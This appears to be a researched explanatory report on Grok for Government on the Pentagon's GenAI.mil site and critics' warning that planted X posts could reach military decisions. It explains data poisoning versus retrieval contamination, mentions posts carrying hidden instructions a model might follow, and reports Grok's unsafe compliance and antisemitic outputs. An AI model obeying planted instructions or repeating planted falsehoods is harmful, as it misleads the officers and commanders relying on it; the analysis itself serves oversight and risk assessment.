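# Grok and live data from X on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform

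## GenAI.mil, Grok and the warning about posts from X

GenAI.mil is the internal website where US Department of Defense staff can use commercial AI assistants. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. Later that month, the department signed an agreement with xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot and owns the social network X. The department planned to add Grok to the site and promised users "real-time global insights" from X. Critics warned that false or planted posts could pass through Grok into military analysis and influence commanders' decisions.

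In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would "go live later this month", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Grok did not reach GenAI.mil until 31 August 2026, in a version for official use called Grok for Government.

The department is commonly called the Pentagon, after its headquarters. President Trump rebranded it the Department of War by executive order in 2025, but officially changing the name requires an act of Congress, as DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* notes.

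### The platform and its users

GenAI.mil is open to military personnel, civilian employees and contractors, about three million people. To use it, they need a common access card (the Pentagon's standard identity card) and a connection to the Pentagon's nonclassified network. The first invitations appeared as pop-ups on office computers, which some employees suspected were a cybersecurity test, as Lopez reported in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (2025). Posters and an email from Hegseth then told them that the tool was real and that he expected everyone to "log in, learn it and incorporate it" into their work at once. A green banner on the site reminds users what they may share there, and the tool reminds them to double-check its output.

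Most of the advertised work is office work, such as drafting documents, summarizing files, research and formatting. *Department of War Launches Starshield AI's Grok for Government on GenAI.mil*, the War Department's press release of 31 August, gives the examples of market research for people who buy equipment and supply chain management for logisticians. The range may be wider in practice. When someone asked the Gemini version in December 2025 how it would help the department, its list included satellite image analysis. OpenAI's ChatGPT joined the site on the same day as Grok, so users can now get "a first, second and third opinion", as Lopez puts it in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

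Use has grown quickly. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told a conference on 22 September 2026 that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. He said 1.7 million had since used GenAI.mil, and about half a million of them seemed to use it nearly every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, 2026). That same week, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure from a senior official in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The two numbers cannot both be current, because weekly users cannot exceed total users. Mazol's total matches the one in the release of 31 August, so it was probably some weeks old. Neither figure shows how many people choose Grok over the other assistants.

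### Controlled unclassified information and Impact Level 5

Every announcement about the site uses the label "controlled unclassified information" (CUI), which means government information that is not secret but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* gives the official definition. Typical examples are personnel files and technical drawings under export control.

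Impact Level 5 (IL5) is a security level for cloud services. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's computing, sorts cloud services by the sensitivity of the information they may hold and by the damage that would follow from its loss, alteration or exposure. The levels in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), its guide for companies that sell cloud services to the military, are these:

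| Impact Level | Information it covers | Usual connection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other unclassified information of low sensitivity | The internet |
| 4 | CUI and other nonpublic mission data | The Pentagon's nonclassified network |
| 5 | CUI that needs stronger protection, and unclassified national security systems | The Pentagon's nonclassified network |
| 6 | Classified information up to secret | The Pentagon's secret network |

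The numbering skips 1 and 3 because DISA merged those levels of an older scheme into the levels above them, as Rice explained in *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (2018). IL5 is the highest level for unclassified material, so a user may put a CUI document into Grok for Government but not a secret one. Mazol said at the September conference that the Pentagon also intends to put frontier models, the most capable ones, on its secret and top secret networks.

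An IL5 accreditation is a reason to trust Grok for Government with sensitive documents, but it has little to do with whether the assistant's answers are true. DISA's criteria include the "integrity" of information, which in computer security means that nobody has altered or destroyed data without permission. A false post on X that reaches a user unchanged has kept its integrity, so the accreditation is no reason to trust what people post there.

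### Grok, xAI, X and SpaceX

Grok is a family of large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The public knows it mainly as a chatbot, available on its own and inside X, the social network called Twitter until 2023.

Elon Musk controls all the companies involved and combined them within a year. X became part of xAI in March 2025. SpaceX, his rocket company, announced in early February 2026 that it was buying xAI, as Tamsut reported in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (2026). SpaceX published the filing for its stock market listing on 20 May, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and its shares began trading in June. In July xAI renamed itself SpaceXAI, though the older name is still more familiar. The government product is called Starshield AI, after SpaceX's secure satellite network, Starshield,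 according to Gizmodo's *US Military Rolls Out Custom Versions of ChatGPT and Grok for Warfighters*.

SpaceX supplies Grok to the Pentagon and also owns X, the network whose posts were to come with it, and it promotes the combination as an advantage. In its listing papers, SpaceX told investors that Grok has "continuous, proprietary access to real-time data inflows through its integration with X", as Social Media Today reported. According to the same papers, X has about 550 million users and 350 million posts a day. That volume appeals to anyone who wants early word of an event, but it is too large for any human staff to check.

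### How a post can affect a language model

Posts can reach a model's answers by two routes, training and retrieval.

In training, a company runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that its predictions come closer to that text. Afterwards the model has no file of posts to consult. The posts influence its answers through the weights, which stay the same until the company trains the model again. Suppose thousands of accounts on X repeat the false claim for a year that a certain river bridge has collapsed, and a company trains its next model on those posts. A user who asks that model for a route across the river may get the answer that the bridge is down, even though the model ran no search.

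Data poisoning means corrupting a model through its training data. Some press reports use the term more loosely, for any bad content that appears in a chatbot's answers. This obscures the difference between poisoning and retrieval, which can lead a model to give a false answer even when nobody has tampered with its training data.

Retrieval means fetching documents or posts when a user asks a question. Software searches a collection and copies the most promising results into the model's input alongside the question, and the model uses both to write its answer. The model's weights do not change. Suppose an account on X posts at nine in the morning that an explosion has closed a port. At ten past nine, an officer asks an assistant which ports in the region are open. The search finds the post, and the assistant answers that the port is closed. Twenty minutes later the harbor authority denies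 the story, and the same model, given the denial, may answer that the port is open.

Planting a falsehood is much faster through retrieval than through training. A single post may be enough, and it can affect answers within minutes, whereas a post meant for training has no effect until the next model is trained, and even then it is mixed with everything else in the training text. Falsehoods that enter through retrieval are also easier to check and correct. The answer can link to the post, so the user can see who wrote it, and once the post is deleted or the search excludes it, the next answer no longer depends on it. A falsehood in the model's weights has no link attached, and deleting the original posts does not remove it. Both routes lead to contamination, in which false, planted or slanted content from X changes an answer and may then change an analysis or a decision.

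GenAI.mil offered retrieval from its first day. In its launch release, the War Department (2025) advertised "retrieval-augmented generation" and said that Gemini for Government checks its output against Google Search. It presented this as a safeguard that "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", which are statements a model makes up. This is reasonable, because a model with a relevant document in its input has less need to guess. But retrieval does not protect against errors in the document itself, so a faithful summary of a forged document would be false.

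The promised "real-time" feed from X would have to use retrieval. A model's weights contain nothing later than its last training, so news of the past hour can enter an answer only if software fetches it. xAI's announcement, *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025), also promised Pentagon users "unique access" to real-time insights from X. Neither xAI nor the Pentagon explained what an "insight" would be. It might be a set of posts, a summary of them or an alert about a sudden burst of posts on some subject, and each of these would require a system to collect and process recent posts. Separately, if posts from X have shaped Grok's weights, they influence Grok for Government whether or not the Pentagon ever connects it to a live feed.

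### The warning as four claims

The critics' warning is an argument about a sequence of events, and it holds only if four claims are true together:

1. X carries false or planted content on matters that concern the military.
2. Grok finds that content and passes it on in an answer as though it were reliable.
3. A military user puts the answer into an analysis without catching the error.
4. A commander acts on the analysis.

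For the false report of an explosion to divert ships from the port, somebody must first post it. Grok must then pick it out of everything else on X and state that the port is closed. The officer must copy this claim into a briefing on supply routes, and the commander must act on it.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Published doubts about the first are easy to find. Social Media Today, for example, noted that some people think bots and political influence operations dominate X. But even an exact count of planted posts would not show how Grok uses them, since the search might rank them too low to matter, or the answer might include a better source and a note that the reports conflict. Evidence on the second claim has to come from Grok's answers, either in documented incidents or in tests where the researchers know beforehand which posts are false. Nearly everything outsiders can observe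 concerns the public version of Grok, and it applies to Grok for Government only to the extent that the two search X in the same way.

The other two claims are about people and procedures. Testing the software alone cannot show whether an officer will check an answer, because that depends on training, time and what else is available. Assessing the commander's part would require knowing what the staff presented, what other reports were available and whether the decision would have been different without the false one.

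If any step in this sequence fails, the harm that the critics describe does not occur. Grok may find the harbor authority's denial. The officer may phone the port, or ask Gemini and get a different answer. The commander may have a satellite image that shows ships unloading as usual.

The steps are not independent, however. A forgery good enough to pass for a reliable source in Grok's answer is more likely than a crude one to convince the officer too, and an officer who turns to X for confirmation may find only copies of the original post. If the half million daily users Mazol described each asked one question a day, and even one answer in 100,000 repeated a false post, the platform would produce five such answers a day. That rate is invented for illustration, and many of the questions would have nothing to do with current events. How many of the five led to a bad decision would still depend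 on the officers who received them and the commanders they briefed.

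## The promise of January 2026 and the launch of August 2026

xAI's work for the Pentagon goes back to July 2025, when the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI, announced contracts with four companies. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each won an award with a ceiling of $200 million, according to CDAO (2025). A ceiling is the most that the Pentagon may spend under a contract, so the figure does not show what xAI has earned. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which software carries out several steps of a task by itself. The office did not mention X in its announcement, and it described xAI's award in the same terms as the other three.

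The promise about X came on 22 December 2025, when the Pentagon and xAI each published a statement about GenAI.mil. In the War Department release, the Pentagon set "early 2026" as the target for a first deployment and said that all military and civilian staff would be able to use Grok at IL5. It said they would also gain "real-time global insights from the X platform", which would give them "a decisive information advantage". The Pentagon did not explain the advantage. Adversaries can also read public posts on X, so any advantage would have to come from finding or interpreting those posts faster.

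xAI went further and promised "unique access" to the insights. The phrase has two possible meanings. xAI may have meant only that Google and OpenAI, which do not own X, cannot offer the same thing. In that case Pentagon staff might simply get the X search that the public already has in Grok. Or it may have meant a feed that it gives to nobody else, and then incidents and tests involving the public Grok would be a poorer guide to what military users see.

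xAI's statement also contained a condition. Staff across the Pentagon could build the product into their daily work once it was "made generally available at IL5", which suggests that in December it was not. Separately, xAI announced a long-term partnership to supply models for classified work. It spoke of bringing "real-time insights directly to the warfighter" but did not say whether those insights, too, would come from X.

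### Hegseth's speech and the strategy memo

Hegseth gave a firmer date three weeks later, on 12 January 2026. In a speech at SpaceX's base in Starbase, Texas, he said Grok was the next model to join GenAI.mil and would "go live later this month". He added that the world's leading models would "very soon" be on every unclassified and classified network in the department. Neither the Air University account of the speech nor the Associated Press story published by WYSU, *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026), contains any remark by Hegseth about data from X.

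The speech presented a strategy that Hegseth had set out in a six-page memo dated 9 January. In the memo, the Department of War (2026) made GenAI.mil one of seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single leader and monthly progress reports to the deputy secretary. The goal for GenAI.mil was to give three million people access to leading American models "at all classification levels".

In the memo, Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and to treat this as a primary criterion when buying. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" could waive any requirement not set by statute. The office also had 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity". Officials had 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to contracts for AI services, so that a supplier's usage policy could not rule out lawful military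 applications.

The memo does not mention Grok or X. The Department of War's press release accompanying the speech, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, does name Grok, alongside Gemini, as a model for GenAI.mil at IL5 and above, but again omits the X data that the Pentagon had advertised three weeks earlier.

Hegseth said in the speech that "AI is only as good as the data that it receives", as WYSU reported, but the data he discussed was the military's own. The memo gave the services and other parts of the Pentagon 30 days to deliver catalogs of their data and how to access it. The Chief Digital and AI Office may release any Pentagon data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and an office that refuses a request must justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering within seven days. Intelligence data must receive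 parallel treatment.

These orders are separate from the December promise, though both concern data and both came up in announcements about Grok. Hegseth was opening military files to AI systems, and the obvious danger is that sensitive information reaches someone who should not have it. The December promise would bring posts from a public network to military readers, who could be misled by false ones. The memo is therefore no evidence that the Pentagon went ahead with X data, or that it changed its mind. If an intelligence database holds saved social media posts, an assistant connected to it could still repeat them without a live link to X.

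### Seven months of delay

Grok did not go live in January. On 9 February, the Department of War announced in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* that ChatGPT would also join GenAI.mil, without giving a date. On 27 February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department "looks forward to deploying Grok" on GenAI.mil "in the very near future", according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026).

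Four days before Parnell's statement appeared, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) listed Grok among the models already available in the military's unclassified systems. Parnell is the better source on GenAI.mil because he was speaking for the Pentagon and named the platform. Both statements could be true if some staff had Grok outside GenAI.mil. In July 2025 the CDAO said it was already offering commercial models through an Army workspace and several data platforms, but it did not name the models.

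Kelley (2026) reported on 2 July, in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, that more models were still only planned. Grok went live on 31 August, more than eight months after the agreement with xAI and seven months after the end of January, the month Hegseth had named.

In its launch release, the Pentagon gave no reason for the delay. The launch reports by Lopez, DefenseScoop and Quiroz-Gutierrez (*The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, 2026) do not include one either. xAI and SpaceX did not respond when DefenseScoop asked for comment.

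Security approval is one plausible cause. xAI had made its December promise conditional on IL5 availability. In May, it had only recently begun to seek FedRAMP High authorization, a security approval for sensitive government work, according to Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026). This evidence is indirect because FedRAMP High and IL5 are separate approvals.

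Doubts about Grok's safety, which Pentagon officials had raised in memos before the end of February, may also have delayed its launch. But ChatGPT also launched nearly seven months after it was announced, on the same day as Grok. This suggests the delays had at least partly a shared cause, such as the work of adding a new supplier to the platform. Hegseth's new board either could not waive whatever was holding up the launches or chose not to.

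### The December and August releases compared

The Pentagon described Grok quite differently in its two releases. The table compares what it told staff to expect in December with what it said it was delivering in August.

| Feature | 22 December 2025 | 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | xAI for Government's "suite", based on Grok models | Starshield AI's Grok for Government |
| Availability | Target of early 2026 | Launched that day |
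| Security level | IL5, for work with CUI | IL5, for work with CUI |
| Data from X | "Real-time global insights" | No mention |
| Reasoning modes | No mention | Auto, Fast and Expert |
| Workspaces and projects | No mention | Customizable workspaces and persistent projects |
| Playbooks | No mention | Reusable "playbooks" that preserve an organization's knowledge |
| Main benefit | "A decisive information advantage" | Productivity, continuity of knowledge and secure collaboration |
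| Examples of use | "Daily workflows" | Market research and supply chain management |

The Pentagon most clearly kept its promise on the security level. Otherwise, the emphasis moved from news of the outside world to organizing office work through projects and playbooks, which don't need a live source of information. Projects persist between sessions, which helps a team that returns to the same contract every week. Playbooks let one office reuse another's way of doing a task.

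The War Department's August release did not advertise X data, although the Pentagon had presented the feature as a main attraction eight months earlier. The omission does not show that Grok for Government lacks access to X, that the Pentagon rejected such access as unsafe, or that the feature will never arrive. Press releases are short and selective, and this one does not mention web search of any kind.

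Still, the Pentagon's failure to mention live data from X is some evidence that Grok lacked it on launch day. When GenAI.mil opened, the Department of War advertised Gemini's link to Google Search. It would have had good reason to mention live X data too if it had just delivered "a decisive information advantage."

### Whether Grok for Government can search X

None of the published accounts of the launch settles whether Grok on GenAI.mil has live data from X. Lopez, writing for the Pentagon's own news service, repeated the list of reasoning modes, workspaces and playbooks. Quiroz-Gutierrez covered the reasoning modes and the examples of use. Neither mentioned X data. Lopez reported that Pentagon employees can take live and on-demand training for each assistant, so the answer may be widely known among them, but outsiders cannot log in to check.

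The best evidence that X access might be on is the company's sales page for government customers, which now carries the name SpaceXSI. There the company offers agencies a tool that can search "the web, X, and news sources in real time" to find current information for decisions. The page is undated, but it was online in late November 2026, so the company was still selling X search to governments three months after the launch. However, the page describes a general product and does not mention GenAI.mil. The company also offers agencies controlled environments and access controls, and a customer that uses them might well switch off a connection to a public network.

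ChatGPT Mil, the version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, shows that an assistant there can differ from its public version. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop that it has an "Offline Search capability" that gives detailed citations and can be refreshed as new information emerges. The name suggests a stored collection rather than an open connection to the internet, although OpenAI did not describe the mechanism in that report. If the Pentagon required this of OpenAI, it may have required something similar of xAI. Such a collection could include posts from X, but they would be no newer than the last refresh, so "real-time" would no longer be accurate.

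The Pentagon may also add features after the launch. When it announced ChatGPT Mil, it promised "additional features sequenced over time". ChatGPT Mil launched with GPT-5.4 Terra while OpenAI was already preparing to bring in GPT-5.6 Terra, according to DefenseScoop's source. For Grok, the Pentagon's release gave neither a schedule of later features nor the model version. Without the version, it is harder to apply findings about a particular public Grok to the one on GenAI.mil, even findings about the effects of training.

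### Agreements for classified networks

In February 2026, while GenAI.mil users were still waiting for Grok, xAI signed an agreement that allows the military to use the model in classified systems, a defense official confirmed to Axios. Until then, Anthropic's Claude had been the only model available in the systems that handle the military's most sensitive intelligence work, weapons development and battlefield operations.

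The Pentagon had reason to want a replacement for Claude because it was demanding that suppliers permit "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard. Defense officials admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult, and it was unclear whether Grok could do so or how long it would take.

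On 1 May, the Pentagon then announced a wider set of agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle in the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Some reports count seven companies because the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours after its first announcement (Breaking Defense, 2026). The release does not name xAI or Grok, but SpaceX "now includes xAI", according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026).

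The May agreements cover Impact Level 6 (secret) and Impact Level 7. Level 7 presumably refers to networks above secret, but it does not appear in DISA's guide for cloud companies, and the Pentagon did not define it in the release.

The critics' warning fits the Pentagon's stated purposes for these networks better than it fits anything in the GenAI.mil launch. The Pentagon wants the models to "elevate situational understanding" and help military personnel make decisions in complex operations. A false report about a port would matter more in those operations than in a market research file.

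The Pentagon said nothing in the May release about bringing X data onto classified networks. The closest thing to a public plan is xAI's earlier promise of "real-time insights" for the warfighter, which does not name a source. The agreements also do not show that anyone is using Grok on those networks. The Pentagon said in the release that the companies would provide resources to deploy their products, but it set no dates.

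### How much people use Grok

The Pentagon's user counts for GenAI.mil don't measure use of Grok. The platform had passed one million users by 9 February, and had 1.3 million by 1 May and almost 1.7 million by 2 July, all before Grok was available on it. The figure of more than 1.7 million in Grok's launch release also counts people who joined before Grok was added.

In September, Graham reported more than two million users in one week. If that number and the August total are both accurate, at least 300,000 people joined within about a month of the launch, after the total had barely changed all summer. The new assistants may have attracted them, but ChatGPT is much better known than Grok, and the Pentagon's releases don't break down use by product. The Pentagon ought to have those figures, because Hegseth's January memo directed the Chief Digital and AI Office to measure how much people use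 each AI system and to base future funding decisions mainly on such measures.

Elsewhere in the federal government, Grok has had little success. Reuters reviewed the government's inventory of AI uses for 2025 and found more than 400 entries that named a supplier. The counts for xAI and three of its competitors, which make up only part of that total, were:

| Supplier or technology | Entries |
|---|---|
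| OpenAI's models, including Microsoft Copilot | 234 |
| Google's Gemini and other Alphabet products | 33 |
| Anthropic's Claude | 26 |
| xAI or Grok | 3 |

Grok cost 42 cents per agency, so price was not the obstacle. Staff at the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Health and Human Services used it for modest tasks such as first drafts and social media posts. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Election Assistance Commission had it only in limited tests.

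The inventory is weak evidence about the military because it excludes the Pentagon and usually omits national security work. Many agencies also left the product name blank, and the inventory covers only Grok's first months in federal use, since the agreement that opened Grok to agencies dates from September 2025. These flaws can't explain all of the gap between 3 entries and 234, but the gap reflects only early use by civilian offices.

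One source with direct knowledge told Reuters that many Pentagon staff members preferred other companies' tools to Grok. The source said that people at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, used Gemini for engineering analysis and preferred Claude for coding, writing and research. They generally did not use Grok, which the source called "just not the best model out there". This is a single anonymous account from three months before Grok reached GenAI.mil, and DARPA's engineers are not typical of the Pentagon's three million employees. People familiar with the discussions told The Wall Street Journal that officials have found Grok good at playing the adversary in war games.

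Low use would reduce the number of contaminated answers, but perhaps not in proportion. Staff who want help with a travel form have no particular reason to choose Grok over Gemini or ChatGPT. If X search becomes available, staff who want early news of an attack or a closed port would have the strongest reason to choose Grok, and planted posts are most likely to affect the answers to their questions.

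## What critics and federal reviewers said, and how the Pentagon answered

Most critics of Grok at the Pentagon objected to the sexualized images the chatbot had made, its antisemitic posts of July 2025, possible leaks of military data, or Musk's influence over the contract. Few objected to the X feed, and those who did offered little evidence. Some of the better-known criticism supports one part of the warning about contamination. Federal reviewers also made a claim about "data poisoning", which sounds like the same warning but may refer to a different problem.

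### Who objected to the X feed

One early reaction to the December promise was mockery. Boing Boing's *Hegseth adds Grok to US “AI arsenal,” enemies reportedly dying of laughter* quoted the Pentagon's line about real-time insights and noted that this was the same Grok that had "hallucinated news, echoed viral nonsense". Of these two faults, only echoing viral nonsense bears on contamination, because that material comes from people online rather than from the model. The blog also described GenAI.mil as a tool for desk workers, so it did not foresee harm to command decisions.

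An unsigned comment in Improve the News' *Pentagon to Deploy Musk’s Grok AI Amid Deepfake Scandal* went much further, saying that military intelligence decisions would now rely on an AI that "scrapes misinformation and fake news from X". The comment makes all four claims in one sentence, with no case or test to support any of them. The site printed it beside an equally heated passage praising the deployment, so it is best read as one side of a staged debate.

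The better-known critics objected for other reasons. J.B. Branch, who works on technology companies at the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the Pentagon's choice of Grok "a national security disgrace" in January 2026, Common Dreams reported. He cited the sexualized images of women and children that Grok had generated and the danger of giving such a system access to classified or sensitive data. The images are a reason to doubt xAI's safety standards, but a chatbot that refused every request for such images could still repeat a false report that a port had closed.

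Six Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth on 9 February, in a letter published by Senator Ossoff's office (2026). They asked how the Pentagon would stop Grok from promoting racist conspiracy theories and sexual content, and whether X or any third party would have access to the Pentagon's prompts, outputs or logs. The question about access concerns Pentagon data leaking out rather than posts on X contaminating Grok's answers. The question about conspiracy theories is more relevant to live data from X, since people spread them there, but the senators did not ask where Grok had found them.

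They also asked whether the Pentagon had compared Grok with other assistants before Hegseth's announcement. A full answer might have shown whether Grok repeats falsehoods more often than its rivals.

### Warren's first letter and the training of Grok

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth on 10 September 2025, three months before the Pentagon promised the X feed. Her letter still connected posts on X with Grok's reliability. According to Senator Warren's office (2025), in *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract*, all generative AI makes mistakes, but Grok is unique because Musk asked X users to help train it and they responded with conspiracy theories and disinformation.

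This warning is about training, and it supports the claim that X carries false content. It is weaker evidence that Grok repeats such content, because that would require xAI to have trained Grok on those replies and the training to have changed Grok's answers. xAI may have discarded the worst replies. Warren also complained that Grok gave wrong names and dates when people asked about historical events and natural disasters, but a language model can make such errors without any exposure to false posts.

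MeriTalk's *Sen. Warren Questions Pentagon’s Use of Musk’s Grok AI* quotes Warren's warning that Grok "could harm DoD's strategic decision-making". According to Common Dreams, she based this on Grok's tendency toward "inaccurate outputs and misinformation". Her warning concerns the last of the four claims, that a commander acts on a false answer. She does not explain in the quoted passage why the commander's staff would fail to catch the error first.

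Much of the rest of the letter was about Musk. Warren asked whether officials had discussed the contract with him while he worked for the government, and whether he could use Pentagon data against his competitors. She also asked who would be accountable for operational failures caused by Grok. That question would apply to a decision based on a planted post, although she did not mention that scenario.

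In AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, AI safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf argued that AI companies "and even adversaries" can always tamper with a model to make it express a particular view. Her example was Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025, which she attributed to a change xAI's own team had made to the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any conversation. An adversary could tamper with Grok by planting false posts on X, but removing every such post would not stop a company from altering its own model.

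### Public Citizen's letters and Branch's articles

Public Citizen directed much of its campaign at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues rules on how federal agencies use AI. In 2025 more than 30 advocacy groups argued in a letter to the OMB that federal use of Grok went against the administration's efforts to keep "ideological bias" out of AI models, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. Branch (2025) reported in *The US Government’s Use of Elon Musk’s Grok AI* that a coalition wrote again on 29 October. In February 2026 Public Citizen sent a third letter, again with more than 30 signatories.

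In September 2025 Public Citizen said Grok had generated "racist, antisemitic, conspiratorial, and false content", along with deepfakes and other abuses. This supports the claim that Grok gives false answers, but it does not show whether the falsehoods came from X, another source or the model itself.

In *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, Branch based his legal argument mainly on the sexualized images and the absence of testing that outsiders could verify. He described suspension as ordinary risk management, which agencies could carry out under existing rules while they reviewed the product. To the objection that every language model has flaws, he replied that flaws elsewhere do not excuse Grok's. That is a fair answer where the fault is sexual images of children. It works less well for contamination, where the comparison between models matters a great deal, because an officer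 who loses access to Grok will probably ask Gemini or ChatGPT instead, and the web pages those assistants read can also contain false information.

*The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026), an article in Lawfare, came closest to the warning about contamination. It discussed the trial of Grok at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where staff used the model to answer questions, summarize material and draft documents. Branch wrote that these tasks shape how analysts "frame problems, interpret evidence, and build institutional knowledge". He added that Grok had a history of citing conspiracy theories and white nationalist sources. The Department of Energy's own inventory listed Grok's pre-deployment testing as still in progress.

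These points support two of the four claims: that Grok presents bad sources as reliable, and that its answers can end up in an analysis. Branch described a plausible mechanism but gave no case of an analyst whom Grok had misled. He mentioned X's real-time data only to describe how Musk had marketed Grok. His concern about the Pentagon was that Grok might expose intelligence, and he did not discuss false posts reaching the Pentagon.

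### Reviews inside the government

On 27 February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials at several agencies had questioned the "safety and reliability" of xAI's tools. The warnings came before that week's agreement to use Grok in classified systems, according to the article's opening, quoted in Political Wire's *Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026). Much of the public information about these reviews comes from the newspaper's unnamed sources.

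The Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office declined to pursue any use of Grok during the Biden administration. The office's staff found it difficult to track the sources of Grok's training data, thought its safety guardrails were weak and said it did not follow federal standards for responsible AI. They also thought xAI had done too little red teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses).

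The complaint about training data is relevant to contamination because a buyer who cannot find out what a company trained its model on has no good way to check for planted material. The lack of disclosure made the risk hard to measure, but it was not evidence that anyone had planted anything.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, reviewed several language models in November 2024. People familiar with the classified review told the newspaper that it found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with other models, including Claude, and that this deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. The published account does not specify the concerns, which could be leaks, poor protection against hackers or openness to manipulation. The review took place almost two years before Grok reached GenAI.mil, and xAI has released newer models since.

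The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, reached a more favorable conclusion in 2025. A planned agreement with xAI had fallen through after the July posts, according to a Wired report cited by FedScoop. In August the agency said it was applying "the same due diligence" to every supplier, FedScoop reported. Zach Whitman, its chief AI officer, told FedScoop that GSA approves model families based on whether they pass its evaluations, and that a safety board would consider Grok 3 and Grok 4 together.

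GSA's safety team then tried to reproduce the failures reported in July. It tested both models for systemic bias and looked for the root cause. The chief data officer's office studied the results and decided that Grok 4 was fit for use within the safety team's guidelines, a GSA official told FedScoop. The official said GSA was still monitoring the models and running safety benchmarks. In September GSA announced its agreement with xAI.

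This approval is the best official evidence in Grok's favor, because the testers had looked for a known failure. However, the official did not say whether they reproduced it, and he gave no scores. The tests he described dealt with bias and offensive answers, so they would not necessarily have shown whether Grok repeats a false report it has just found on X. The White House had also reportedly pressed GSA to make Grok available "ASAP", according to Common Dreams.

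By February 2026, a GSA team that studied AI had sent the agency's leaders a less favorable report. The team wrote that Grok's safety failures went beyond rare cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". "Unsafe compliance" means a model does what a user asks when it should refuse, and "unguarded" presumably means without added filters or restrictions. The report therefore does not necessarily contradict the earlier approval, which covered use within guidelines.

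GSA was offering Grok to other agencies while leaving it off USAi, its own site where federal employees can try different models. The Journal's sources said safety concerns were the main reason. Officials added xAI's logo to the site as instructed, but the site offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

A model's tendency to obey users is different from a tendency to treat posts as true, but the two could be related if a post contains hidden instructions and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The published quotations from the GSA report do not cover this possibility.

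A team under Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, sent memos up the chain of command that described Grok's safety problems and questioned whether it met government ethics standards. Johnson left in mid-February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter. He did not confirm this when the newspaper contacted him, but pointed to a LinkedIn post in which he praised his team and wrote that it had faced "impossible situations".

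### The claim about data poisoning

The Journal also reported a finding that resembles the critics' warning. People who had reviewed Grok "in the government setting" said recent testing showed it was more susceptible than other models to data poisoning, which the newspaper described as manipulated, biased or inaccurate data that "corrupts the underlying data sets". The tests are unpublished, and the passage does not identify the testers or the version of Grok, or give a figure for how much more susceptible Grok was.

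Taken literally, this definition describes training, and it fits the earlier complaint from the Pentagon's AI office about untraceable training data. If this reading is correct, switching off X Search, the tool Grok uses to find and read posts, would not remove the weakness from Grok for Government.

It is harder to see how government reviewers would have tested for this. Measuring how easily poisoned data changes a model in training requires training a model on poisoned data, and outside reviewers cannot normally retrain a company's latest commercial model. The reviewers could have experimented on Grok 2.5, an older model that xAI had released openly by August 2025, or xAI could have helped them.

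A test of retrieval would have been much simpler. Reviewers could give several assistants the same question and the same forged report, then count how often each repeated the forgery. If they tested retrieval, "the underlying data sets" might mean the documents that an assistant searches. The claim remains ambiguous because the newspaper's wording suggests that reviewers tested training, while the practical difficulties of doing so make retrieval plausible.

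The answer matters because the two kinds of test would support different conclusions. Suppose reviewers asked each model 100 questions with a forged post attached, and Grok repeated 40 of the forgeries while a rival repeated 20. This would be direct evidence that Grok passes on false posts more readily. The same scores on a training test would suggest that xAI needs to be more careful than its competitors about training data, but would not show how Grok handles a post from the past hour. Neither result would show that anyone had planted material for Grok to find.

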